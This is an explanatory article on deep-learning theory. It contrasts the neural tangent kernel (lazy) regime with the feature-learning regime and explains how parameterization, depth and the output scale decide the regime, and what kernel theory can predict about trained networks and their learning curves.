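# Does feature learning make neural networks harder to predict and audit than kernel-regime models?

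## What are the kernel regime and the feature-learning regime?

The kernel regime and the feature-learning regime are two ways a neural network can change during training. In the kernel regime, the network's internal representations barely change while its output changes substantially, and the network behaves like a much simpler model that is linear in its parameters. In the feature-learning regime, the internal representations also change, in ways that depend on the data. The distinction comes from the theory of very large networks, most of it written since 2018. It may affect whether people can predict what a network will do or explain afterwards why it did it.

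A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as an image or text, into an output. Its parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. Training starts from initial values θ₀, usually random, and uses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the shift.

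A neural network has hidden layers of neurons between its input and output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as tanh or the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that a hidden layer produces for a given input are its activations, or features, and the number of neurons in the layer is its width. A developer can record all of the weights and activations. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity, because the rules of training are visible but the interactions among billions of parameters are hard to follow.

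### The linearised model

Take a network at its starting parameters and ask how its output on an input x responds to a small change in each of them. The answer is the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), a list with one slope per parameter. Extending those slopes in a straight line gives the first-order Taylor expansion of the network, or its linearised model:

g(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results". The parameters θ appear only in the difference θ − θ₀, whose coefficients do not depend on θ, so the model is linear in its parameters (strictly, affine, because of the constant first term). The input x still passes through all the nonlinear functions of the original network when f and ∇f are computed.

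A network with one neuron shows both properties. Let f(x; a, w) = a·tanh(wx), and start from a = 1 and w = 1. The gradient has two entries, tanh x and x(1 − tanh² x), and the linearised model comes to

g(x; a, w) = a·tanh x + (w − 1)·x(1 − tanh² x)

If the changes in a and w both double, the departure from the starting function doubles exactly. Doubling x has no such simple effect. Fitting g to data is therefore ordinary linear regression, except that the explanatory variables are the entries of the gradient and not the raw input. (Theorists also study the opposite simplification, the deep linear network. It drops the nonlinear functions, so that the output is linear in x, but remains nonlinear in the weights because the weight matrices multiply one another.)

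One can also expand a network around the parameters it has after a long training run, instead of its random initial parameters, to study how it would respond to a little more training.

### The neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The simplest example is the inner product x·x′, which is the only comparison between inputs that linear regression uses. Other kernels first turn each input into a longer list of features and take the inner product of those lists. A kernel method predicts the output for a new input from a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples.

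Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, identified the kernel that governs a network under gradient descent. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the network's gradients on two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

The NTK measures how strongly a training step on one example affects the output on another input. Suppose gradient descent takes a step on a single example x′, and write ℓ′ for the slope of the loss with respect to the output on that example. The step changes the parameters by −η·ℓ′·∇f(x′; θ). The output on any other input x then changes by approximately the dot product of ∇f(x; θ) and that parameter change, which is −η·ℓ′·K(x, x′). In the one-neuron network above, K(1, 2) is about 0.79 and K(−1, 2) is about −0.79, so a step that raises the output at x = 2 also raises it at x = 1 and lowers it by the same amount at x = −1.

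For the linearised model, the change is exact, and K stays fixed because the gradient is always taken at θ₀. After any number of steps, the model's output is its starting output plus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. In a real network, the gradient changes as the parameters change, so the kernel changes too. The "empirical NTK" is the kernel computed from an actual finite network at a given checkpoint.

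### The two regimes

Every smooth network resembles its linearised model for the first few steps of training. In the kernel regime, the network and its linearised model follow similar paths until training stops. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this less expected case "lazy training". In the paper's test for it, the loss must fall by a large fraction over a step while the gradient ∇f changes by a small fraction, so that the network reaches a good fit before the linear approximation fails. The argument doesn't require the model to be large or to be a neural network.

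A wide network can learn while its parameters hardly move because many small changes add up. If the last hidden layer has n neurons, the network multiplies their weighted sum by 1/√n, and each output weight moves by about 1/√n, then each neuron changes the output by about 1/n. Together, n such changes in the same direction change the output by an amount of order one. Jacot and colleagues proved that in fully connected networks with this scaling, the NTK, which starts out random and drifts during training at finite width, approaches a fixed, non-random kernel as the width goes to infinity. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that with a small enough learning rate, the network's path stays within a distance of order 1/√n of the linearised model's path. They also measured the kernel's drift in networks with three hidden layers.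 After some 131,000 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits, the relative change in the empirical NTK was roughly proportional to 1/n.

The essay *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* informally describes feature learning as intermediate neurons coming to represent things that are useful for the task, such as curves, elements of grammar or cats. The standard formal definition, from *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020), does not require neurons to represent anything meaningful. Under this definition, a rule for scaling up a network admits feature learning if, as the width goes to infinity, training can change the typical activation in the last hidden layer by an amount that does not shrink to zero.

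Activations could in principle change during training without making the features more useful. If training only rotated a layer's activations, every pair of inputs would stay exactly as similar as before, and a new output layer trained on those features would gain nothing. Yang and Hu therefore also examine the feature kernel, which is the inner product of two inputs' activations divided by the width. They prove that, in the networks they consider, the activations change in the infinite-width limit if and only if this kernel does.

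They then prove that any scaling rule in their class that neither blows up nor leaves the output frozen leads to either feature learning or the kernel regime, but never both. This does not follow from the definitions alone, because they define the kernel regime only by how the output evolves. The proof assumes a fully connected network with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, and a training time that does not grow with the width. Without these assumptions, the result can fail. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer, in which only the first layer trains, satisfies both definitions.

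The theorem concerns the infinite-width limit, and a network of finite width can lie between the two regimes. The tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich (µP) regimes* (2024) places them at opposite ends of a single scale of "richness". µP, the maximal-update parameterization, is a scaling rule under which every layer learns features at any width. Terminology also varies. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) treats "kernel" and "lazy" as synonyms, and does the same with "rich" and "active".

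A small experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, shows the contrast. A network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. At one output scale, the 200 weight vectors grow and gather around the directions of the three teacher neurons, so someone who inspected them could learn something about the task. At a scale 300 times larger, the loss still falls, but the weights barely change from their values before training.

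### The dispute over "feature learning"

Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning "much debated", but say everyone requires at least that hidden activations change from their initial values. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue that, by a suitable measure, this also happens in the kernel regime. They argue that individual neurons change less as the layer widens, but the layer as a whole still changes. They support this with a theorem that the inner product between two inputs' activations keeps changing during training, with probability 1, even as the last hidden layer grows.

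Much of the disagreement arises because Yang and Hu divide the inner product by the width, n, while St-Arnaud and colleagues do not. If each of n neurons moves by about 1/√n, the layer's total change has a length of about √(n × 1/n) = 1, which does not vanish as n grows. But the layer's activation vector has a length of about √n, so the change does vanish relative to that length. St-Arnaud and colleagues' newer paper also keeps the last hidden layer finite while the other layers grow without limit, whereas Yang and Hu let all the layers grow together. Both results can be true. Jacot and colleagues had remarked in 2018 that the collective change is significant and that the lower layers could not learn without it.

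The experimental support is weaker. St-Arnaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a text dataset and found that the last hidden layer moved by a total of 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at a width of 30,000. The largest movement of any single neuron averaged 0.096 at the smaller width and 0.138 at the larger. This single-neuron figure rises with width, but under kernel-regime theory it should shrink, so these runs are weak evidence about the limit. Their other objection, that Yang and Hu's theory depends on networks without nonlinear functions, does not apply to the exclusion theorem, which covers nonlinear networks of any depth.

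The proportional measure, by which the kernel regime has no feature learning, seems better for most purposes. When developers reuse a trained network by fitting a new output layer to its features, the result depends on how similar the features of any two inputs are. If training changes the features by a vanishing proportion, the result is the same as with random features.

Other papers define the regimes differently. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) uses the NTK alone, calling learning lazy if the kernel stays constant and rich if it changes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that two categories are too coarse, and distinguishes subtypes of feature learning by how the geometry of the activations changes. All these definitions differ from the sense of "features" in interpretability research, where features are meaningful units that a person might recognise. Activations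 can change a great deal without becoming easier to interpret, and Simon and colleagues list the connection between the two senses as an open problem.

### What "predict" and "audit" can mean

Suppose a bank trains a network to score loan applications. Before training, it might want to calculate the score the trained network will give a particular applicant. Lee and colleagues show that, for a linearised model with squared loss, a formula gives this score without any training run. The bank might instead want to know only whether a second run, from different random starting weights, would produce the same score. Researchers can test this kind of agreement without a formula. For example, in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) compare the losses of networks of different widths, and then their outputs on a single held-out example.

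Prediction can also mean extrapolating from small models to a large one. A developer can train several small models and fit a curve to their losses to estimate the large model's loss, or reuse their best learning rate. Prediction can also mean forecasting how large a network must be, or how long it must train, before it can do something new, such as score applications in a language that is rare in its data.

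Auditing begins after the network is trained. A rejected applicant might ask which training records led to the refusal and whether the decision would have been different without them, which data attribution tries to answer. A regulator might want a certificate, a proof that the decision could not be flipped by any small change to the stated income, or by tampering with fewer than some number of training records. An inspector might search the hidden layers for a pattern of activations that represents the applicant's postcode.

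These tasks require different kinds of knowledge, and feature learning could make one harder without affecting another. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory is aimed more at accurate average-case predictions of coarse quantities than at rigorous worst-case bounds. A good forecast of the bank's overall error rate would meet that aim, but it would give the regulator no guarantee about any single applicant.

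## What decides which regime a network trains in?

A network of any width can train in either regime. For networks of infinite width, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) attributes the regime to the relationship between the width, the initial size of the weights and the learning rate. Depth and the length of training matter too. All of these affect how far the weights and activations must move before the output fits the data. If they need to move only slightly, the gradient ∇f barely changes and the linearised model stays accurate.

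### A sum over n neurons

The one-neuron network a·tanh(wx) extends to n neurons by adding up n copies, each with its own two weights, and dividing the sum by some number D:

f(x) = [a₁·tanh(w₁x) + … + aₙ·tanh(wₙx)] / D

Suppose the weights start out random and "of order one", meaning that their typical size is about 1 at any width.

Setting D = √n gives the NTK parameterization. At the start, the n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves a sum of about √n and an output of order one. The slope of the output with respect to a₁ is tanh(w₁x)/√n, so a gradient step with a learning rate of order one moves a₁ by about 1/√n, and w₁ by a similar amount. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that pushes the output the desired way, so the neurons' changes to the output, about 1/n each, add up to order one. At n = 10,000, each weight moves by about 0.01 and the output by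 about 1.

Setting D = n makes the output an average over the neurons, which starts at about 1/√n, or 0.01. If the learning rate stays of order one, a step moves each weight and the output by only about 0.0001, so the network learns almost nothing. With a learning rate of order n, each weight moves by about 1 and each neuron changes the output by about 1/n, so the output again moves by about 1. This is the mean-field parameterization. The outputs make similar progress under both rules, but the weights move by about 100% of their size under this one and by 1% under the other.

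The small movement also keeps the first network close to linear in its parameters. When a₁ and w₁ both move, the change in the output includes the product of the two movements, which the linearised model leaves out. At n = 10,000, these products, summed over all the neurons, contribute at most about 0.01 to the output when D = √n, and up to about 1 when D = n.

Chizat and colleagues prove a bound that covers other choices of D. They measure how strongly the gradient changes relative to the progress in the loss, and show that for large n this measure is at most about 1/√n + D/n, leaving out constants. At n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 for D = √n and about 1 for D = n. Any divisor that grows more slowly than n therefore leads to the kernel regime once n is large enough. A small value guarantees lazy training, but a large value does not prove that the features move.

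### The output multiplier

The two rules differ only in the factor that multiplies the sum. If that factor is written as α/n, α = 1 gives the mean-field rule and α = √n gives the NTK rule. Chizat and colleagues studied α, the output multiplier, separately from width and showed that a large enough α makes almost any smooth model train lazily.

Multiplying the output by α multiplies its gradient with respect to the weights by α, so the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in the output. The learning rate has to fall as 1/α² to keep the steps from overshooting. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by at most order 1/α, and their path differs from the linearised model's by at most order 1/α². The proof requires the output to start at zero, because the multiplier would otherwise magnify a random starting output. Researchers arrange this by subtracting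 the starting output or by pairing each neuron with a copy that has the opposite output weight.

A network without the tanh can be solved exactly, and the solution shows how gradual the change between regimes is. Let f(x) = (α/n)·(a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)·x, with one training example, x = 1, and a target of 1. Suppose the output starts at zero and the steps are very small. Let Q be the sum of all the squared weights and S the sum of the products aᵢwᵢ. Gradient descent changes both but keeps Q² − 4S² constant. Q starts at about 2n and S at 0, and S must reach n/α for the output to reach 1. The NTK on this example is proportional to Q, so it grows by a factor of √(1 + 1/α²) over training.

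The kernel grows about tenfold with α = 0.1, by 41% with α = 1, and by 0.005% with α = 100, which is the value the NTK rule gives at a width of 10,000. The formula has no sharp boundary between the regimes, and width matters only if α depends on it.

The experiment with the three-neuron teacher varied the same multiplier. Simon and colleagues put α/n in front of a sum over 200 neurons. The weights gathered around the teacher's directions in the rich run, with α = 0.1, and hardly moved in the lazy run, with α = 30. For 200 neurons, the NTK rule corresponds to α = √200, or about 14, so the lazy run was somewhat lazier than under that rule. The mean-field rule corresponds to α = 1, so the rich run had an output ten times smaller than under that rule.

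In the original version, Chizat and colleagues used only 20 neurons and 15 training points, and varied the initial size of the weights instead of the output multiplier α. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input), this has the same effect, because doubling every weight quadruples the output, just as multiplying α by four does. They also trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, with multipliers from 1 to 10 million. To check which regime each network trained in, they measured the share of ReLU neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training. In widened networks with a multiplier of 10 million, the share averaged 100%.

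In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) started from µP and divided the network's output by a number γ, which plays the role of 1/α. They varied γ from 0.00001 to 100,000 in models including fully connected and convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, all of ordinary finite width.

When γ was small and the learning rate scaled as γ², runs with different values of γ had the same loss curves. This suggests that realistic networks, including transformers, can reach the kernel limit without being extremely wide. When γ was large, the best learning rate grew only as γ^(2/L), where L is the number of layers of weights. The linear example above has L = 2 and gives the same two exponents, because the largest usable learning rate is inversely proportional to the kernel. Its final kernel is proportional to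 α√(α² + 1), which is close to α² when α is large and to α when α is small.

Strong feature learning also takes time. At large γ, the activations have to move a long way before the output changes much, so for a given number of training steps, the network does not train at all if γ is above a certain value.

### Deep networks

A deep network also has weights between its hidden layers, and dividing by n at every layer shrinks the signal too much. The n terms that enter a neuron have random signs at the start of training, so their sum is about √n, and dividing by n leaves a signal of about 1/√n. The next layer shrinks it again. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) shows that under such scaling, the inputs to every layer after the first start at zero when the width is infinite. The hidden layers therefore need the √n scaling, which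 preserves the signal's size.

Yang and Hu describe each parameterization by powers of the width. Each layer has one power for a fixed multiplier on its weights and one for their initial size, and a single power sets the learning rate for the whole network. Some combinations are equivalent, because changing the multipliers can offset changes in the initial sizes and the learning rate. The table below folds the multipliers into those two quantities, which gives each layer its own effective learning rate. "Start" is a weight's typical initial size, and "rate" is its effective learning rate. The entries omit constant factors and hold for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small sample of the training data.

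| Parameterization | Input to first hidden layer | Between hidden layers | Last hidden layer to output | Regime at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, at its largest stable learning rate | start 1, rate 1/n | start 1/√n, rate 1/n | start 1/√n, rate 1/n | Kernel |
| NTK | start 1, rate 1 | start 1/√n, rate 1/n | start 1/√n, rate 1/n | Kernel |
| Mean-field (two-layer networks) | start 1, rate n | none | start 1/n, rate 1/n | Feature learning |
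| Maximal-update (µP) | start 1, rate n | start 1/√n, rate 1 | start 1/n, rate 1/n | Feature learning |

Compared with the NTK parameterization, µP divides the initial output weights by √n and multiplies the learning rate of all earlier layers by n, where n is the network's width. At a width of 10,000, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

A rough calculation shows why both changes are necessary. A training step changes the inputs to a hidden neuron by about the learning rate times n times the size of the output weights. The factor n appears because the update to the incoming weights lines up with the incoming activations, so n contributions add up without cancelling. The size of the output weights appears because the gradient passes through them. The change is therefore about 1/n × n × 1/√n = 1/√n under the NTK parameterization and 1 × n × 1/n = 1 under µP.

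Raising the learning rate alone would not work. If the hidden activations moved by order one while the output weights were still about 1/√n, the output would change by n × 1/√n = √n, or 100 at a width of 10,000. The change in the activations lines up with the output weights, so here too the contributions add up. Smaller output weights prevent this growth, but they also make the initial output vanish as the width increases. Yang and Hu prove that the initial output must vanish in this way under every rule in their class that admits feature learning.

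Atanasov and colleagues derive µP more directly in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*. They take a deep network under the NTK parameterization, multiply its output by a constant c, and set the learning rate in proportion to 1/c². At width n, the inputs to hidden neurons then change by about 1/(c√n) during training, so choosing c = 1/√n makes the change order one at any width. µP is thus the NTK parameterization with the output multiplied by 1/√n and the learning rate scaled to match.

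A less thorough change to the standard parameterization, dividing its output by √n and using a learning rate of order one, also produces feature learning in the later layers, but the first hidden layer changes only by about 1/n. µP adds a higher learning rate for that layer. Yang and Hu show that µP is the only stable rule in their class that makes both the effect of every layer's update and the initial output weights as large as stability allows. µP also lets developers tune a learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one.

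Individual weights in a deep network can move very little even when the network learns features. Under µP, a weight between two hidden layers starts at about 1/√n and moves by about 1/n, so at a width of 10,000 it moves by only about 1% of its size. The activations still change substantially because these small movements are coordinated. Comparing a network's activations or empirical NTK before and after training is therefore a better way to tell which regime it trained in than comparing only its weights.

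The table lists the standard parameterization with a learning rate of 1/n because larger rates make the output diverge in the limit, although finite networks can often tolerate them. Yang and Hu checked the scaling by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers to classify small images. The highest learning rate that worked fell roughly as 1/n under the standard parameterization and stayed constant under µP.

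### The dichotomy and its conditions

Yang and Hu prove that each of these scaling rules leads to feature learning or the kernel regime, but never both, provided the rule is stable and nontrivial. They call a rule stable if nothing grows without bound under it, and nontrivial if training changes the output. The regime depends on a single exponent, r, which they compute from the rule and define so that training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by about n^(−r).

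The network learns features if r = 0 and is in the kernel regime if r > 0. Stability rules out a negative r, which would make the activations blow up. The standard and NTK parameterizations have r = 1/2, and the mean-field and µP parameterizations have r = 0. The theorem assumes SGD and a fixed depth, and it also places conditions on the architecture, the activation function and the training time.

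Feature learning requires r to be exactly zero, so it occupies only part of the boundary of the space of stable, nontrivial rules. All other rules in that space lead to the kernel regime, and there is no intermediate behaviour at infinite width. For example, Yang and Hu show that no rule in their class has a limit that captures a little feature learning by adding a second-order term to the linearised model.

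At finite width, however, a rule on the kernel side of the theorem can still produce substantial feature learning. With r = 0.1, the activations at a width of 10,000 change by about 10,000^(−0.1), or 0.4. Reducing this to 0.01 would require a width of 10²⁰. The theorem classifies the limit correctly, but for a rule like this the limit is little help in predicting how any network we could build will behave.

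Training time also matters. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a network's output and that of its linearised model. The bound is proportional to K²/α, where K is roughly the number of training steps and α is the multiplier, so training for ten times as long would require a multiplier 100 times larger to keep the same guarantee. The actual gap may be smaller than the bound, and under stronger assumptions they prove that it stays small however long training lasts. Without those assumptions, a network that is lazy early in training may not remain so.

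### Depth

All of these results hold the depth fixed while the width grows. Making the network deeper as it widens is another way to keep feature learning, even under the NTK parameterization. Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, analyzes this for a family of scaling rules with one parameter, s, which runs from 0 (the NTK parameterization) to 1 (µP). For values in between, the initial output weights are smaller than under the NTK rule by a factor of n^(s/2), and the learning rate of the earlier layers is higher by a factor of n^s.

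Yaida derives the family from two requirements. The signal must stay about the same size in every hidden layer, and every layer must contribute about equally to the NTK. These leave only the scale of the output layer free. The calculation then gives the leading change in the NTK during training, which is proportional to

L / n^(1 − s)

where L is the depth. Take a network with 10 layers and a width of 10,000. Leaving out constants, this ratio is 0.001 for s = 0, 0.1 for s = 1/2 and 10 for s = 1. If the depth stays fixed, the ratio falls to zero with increasing width for every s below 1, in agreement with Yang and Hu. If the depth grows in proportion to n^(1 − s), the ratio stays constant and the network keeps learning features at any size. At s = 0, this means doubling the depth whenever the width doubles. At s = 1/2, doubling the depth is enough for a fourfold increase in width.

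Under the NTK parameterization, a wide network needs many layers to learn features. At a width of 10,000, raising L/n from 0.001 to 0.1 means going from 10 layers to 1,000. With s = 1/2, L/n^(1 − s) is already 0.1 at 10 layers. Adding layers also makes the outcome depend more on the random initial weights, because variation in the NTK between networks grows with L/n too. Yaida notes that this creates a trade-off between learning features and getting consistent results. The trade-off weakens for s between 0 and 1. If such a network grows with L/n^(1 − s) held constant, L/n goes to zero, so the feature learning remains while this source of variation disappears.

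The regime affects which mathematical methods theorists can use, as well as what the network learns. When the ratio is small, they can treat feature learning as a correction to the kernel regime and approximate it with the first few terms of a series. Under µP the ratio is not small, so they cannot drop the later terms.

Yaida's results are theoretical and concern fully connected networks with smooth nonlinear functions. Yaida does not claim to know which value of s works best in practice. The results also may not carry over to the residual networks that underlie modern language models, in which each layer adds its result to a running total. Simon and colleagues list the ratio of width to depth as a relevant quantity for non-residual networks. Residual networks instead need each layer's contribution to shrink as the number of layers grows. Dividing each contribution by the depth makes the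 running total change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root of the depth makes it vary randomly. Transformers trained in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit is more important to study.

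## What can be calculated before training in the kernel regime?

For a model trained with squared loss, the bank could use the kernel-regime formula to calculate an applicant's score before training, but it would need the whole training set. A related theory needs only summary statistics to estimate the average error on new inputs for any number of training examples.

### The trained function

Let X stand for the n training inputs and Y for their targets. K(X, X) is the n × n matrix of NTK values between all pairs of training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of values between a new input x and each of them. Lee and colleagues show that gradient descent with very small steps takes the linearised model to

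f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the network's output before training, so the last bracket lists the initial errors on the training examples. The inverse matrix accounts for overlap between examples, so that near-duplicates do not count twice. Multiplying by the row K(x, X) then gives the correction at the new input.

For example, suppose the one-neuron network a·tanh(wx) starts with a = 1 and w = 1 and has a single training example, x = 1 with a target of 1. Its initial output at x = 1 is 0.76, which is 0.24 below the target. Since K(1, 1) is 0.76 and K(2, 1) is 0.79, the linearised model's output at x = 2 will have risen by 0.24 × 0.79/0.76 = 0.25, from 0.96 to 1.21, once it fits the training example.

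In an infinitely wide network, K is the same for every random start, but f₀ varies, so the final output on a given input also varies from run to run. Lee and colleagues show that this output has a Gaussian distribution and derive its mean and variance. They trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of the outputs followed the calculated values throughout training. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) presents a software library that automates this calculation. Given a description of an architecture, the library returns the predictions of the infinitely wide version after unlimited training. These predictions closely matched the results of training 100 networks of width 2,048.

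Predicting one particular network, rather than the distribution, requires computing f₀ and the gradients from that network's starting weights. These gradients define the empirical NTK, which Lee and colleagues found predicted finite networks more accurately than the infinite-width kernel did.

### Eigenmodes and the speed of training

Now suppose the one-neuron network has two training examples, at x = 1 and x = 2. A step that corrects one output also changes the other, so the two errors do not shrink independently. The eigenvectors of K(X, X) give the combinations of errors that do shrink independently. One combination, with eigenvalue 1.65, has both outputs wrong in the same direction by similar amounts. The other, with eigenvalue 0.053, has one output too high and the other too low.

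Under squared loss, each combination shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the number of steps. With η = 0.01, the shared error falls to 1% of its starting size after about 280 steps, while the opposite errors take about 8,600, so the smallest eigenvalue determines how long a complete fit takes. A higher learning rate shortens this time, but once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, steps overshoot so far that the errors grow.

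The same idea applies to the whole distribution of inputs, not only to a particular training set. A function φ is an eigenfunction of the kernel if averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives λφ(x), which is the same function scaled by λ, again called the eigenvalue. An eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue is an eigenmode. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions of many common kernels are sine waves. Any target function the kernel can represent is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, with weights vᵢ.

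### How many examples each mode needs

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average test error, using methods that physicists developed for disordered materials. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, reached an equivalent result with simpler algebra. In their version, the average prediction after training on n examples contains a fraction Lᵢ of the target's weight on mode i, where

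Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

The number κ is a soft threshold. Training captures nearly all of a mode whose eigenvalue is far above κ, and almost nothing of one whose eigenvalue is far below it. κ is the value that makes the fractions add up to the number of examples, ΣLᵢ = n. This holds when there is no ridge, a penalty on large weights that keeps the model from fitting the training data exactly.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that this total is exact for any kernel and any complete set of independent target functions. Each training example therefore adds one unit of learning, divided among the modes. A kernel that does better on some targets must do worse on others, and some targets that are simple to write down receive only a tiny share.

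The average squared error on new examples is then

n / (n − ΣLᵢ²) × [Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²]

where σ² is the variance of random noise in the labels, including the test labels. The sum in the brackets is the part of the target that training has missed. The factor in front is always above 1, and measures how much the model overfits.

For a kernel with 10 strong modes of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak modes of eigenvalue 0.001, trained on 100 noiseless examples, the condition on the total becomes 10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.001 + κ) = 100, which gives κ ≈ 0.0101. Training captures 99% of each strong mode and 9% of each weak one, and the overfitting factor is 1.22. If the target is a single strong mode with weight 1, the test error is 1.22 × 0.01², or about 0.0001. If it is a single weak mode with weight 1, the error is 1.22 × 0.91², or about 1.01, which is slightly worse than the error of 1 from a model that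 always outputs zero.

The table follows the weak target as the training set grows.

| Training examples | κ | Fraction of the weak mode learned | Test error without noise | Overfitting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.003 | 2.13 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 1.22 |
| 500 | 0.00104 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 101 |

With 10 examples, the model does much worse than one that always outputs zero. It can fit the weak target's labels on so few inputs using strong modes, which makes its predictions wrong everywhere else. Simon, Dickens and colleagues calculate for which modes a few examples are worse than none. In this kernel, these are the modes with eigenvalues below about 0.45.

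The error is low at 1,000 examples only because the labels are clean. The kernel has 1,010 modes, so an exact fit leaves almost no spare degrees of freedom, and noise with a variance of just 0.01 would raise the error to about 1. Canatar and colleagues found such peaks in error in real learning curves with noisy labels and showed that a ridge penalty can reduce them.

Stopping training early has much the same effect as penalizing large weights, so a ridge can also represent training time. As training continues, κ falls until it reaches a floor that depends on the number of examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues calculate that more data would barely change the test error at a given training time before κ reaches this floor, and that more training would barely help afterwards. They used this to explain an earlier observation that image classifiers' test error hardly depended on the size of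 the training set early in training, and reproduced the pattern with a kernel on handwritten digits.

Conservation of the total is a theorem, but the error formula depends on an approximation. Its derivation replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian random variables that have the same averages and variances. Simon, Dickens and colleagues call this step nonrigorous, so the support for the formula is partly experimental.

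### Tests on real data

Canatar and colleagues applied the theory to the NTK of a two-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The kernel needs fewer examples to separate 0s from 1s than 8s from 9s, and the calculated curves matched both tasks. The eigenvalues are almost the same in the two cases, so they alone would not have predicted which task is harder. Separating 0s from 1s is easier because the labels put more of their weight on the strongest modes, a property that Canatar and colleagues call task-model alignment.

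Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested the theory on finite networks as well as kernels. Its predictions agreed well with the errors of networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In one experiment, the agreement remained good down to a width of 20.

The formula requires the eigenmodes of the full data distribution and the target's weight on each of them. In these tests, the researchers estimated both from a large sample of data, an advantage that a forecaster would lack. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, removed part of this requirement. They consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product, which include the infinite-width NTKs of fully connected networks. They propose that the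 eigenfunctions of these kernels are approximately polynomials in the data's principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary most. A polynomial's eigenvalue is a constant for its degree, multiplied by the variance of each component once for every time that component appears in the polynomial.

For example, suppose the inputs have a variance of 4 along component z₁ and 1 along component z₂. The degree-two polynomials based on z₁², z₁z₂ and z₂² then have eigenvalues in the ratio 16:4:1, so the kernel learns them in that order. This can be calculated without a kernel matrix. Measuring how much of the target each polynomial accounts for still requires labelled examples, but the same measurement can be reused for many kernels.

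With this method, Karkada and colleagues predicted the learning curves of several kernels on CIFAR-5m (a synthetic enlargement of CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They predicted the error itself, not just how fast it falls. The proposal has been proven only for Gaussian data, in two limiting cases. It fails when the kernel is too narrow for the spread of the data and, for some kernels, when the data has too few dimensions. It also works less well on MNIST and tables of numbers than on photographs, because simpler data is further from Gaussian.

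They also trained three-layer networks in the feature-learning regime. These networks learned the polynomials in the order the kernel calculation predicted, but their training time grew as 1/√λ rather than the 1/λ given by the exponential formula for a fixed kernel.

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed the empirical NTKs of larger, standard image networks (ResNets), some with random weights and some already trained on ImageNet, and fitted these kernels to new datasets. Generalised cross-validation, an estimator from the 1970s, accurately predicted the test error from the training data alone, over a wide range of dataset sizes and ridge penalties. It multiplies the training error by a factor computed from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix.

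The eigenlearning equations make this less surprising, since they imply that the ratio of test error to training error does not depend on the target. The estimator requires fitting the kernel first, so it replaces testing but not training. More traditional bounds, which rely on the size of the fitted weights, did badly. Wei and colleagues found that these bounds could rise as the training set grew, even while the true error fell.

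### Cost and other limits

The exact formula becomes harder to compute as the training set grows. With n training examples, the matrix K(X, X) has n² entries, and solving directly for the trained function takes time proportional to n³. Ten times as many examples require 100 times the memory and 1,000 times the computation.

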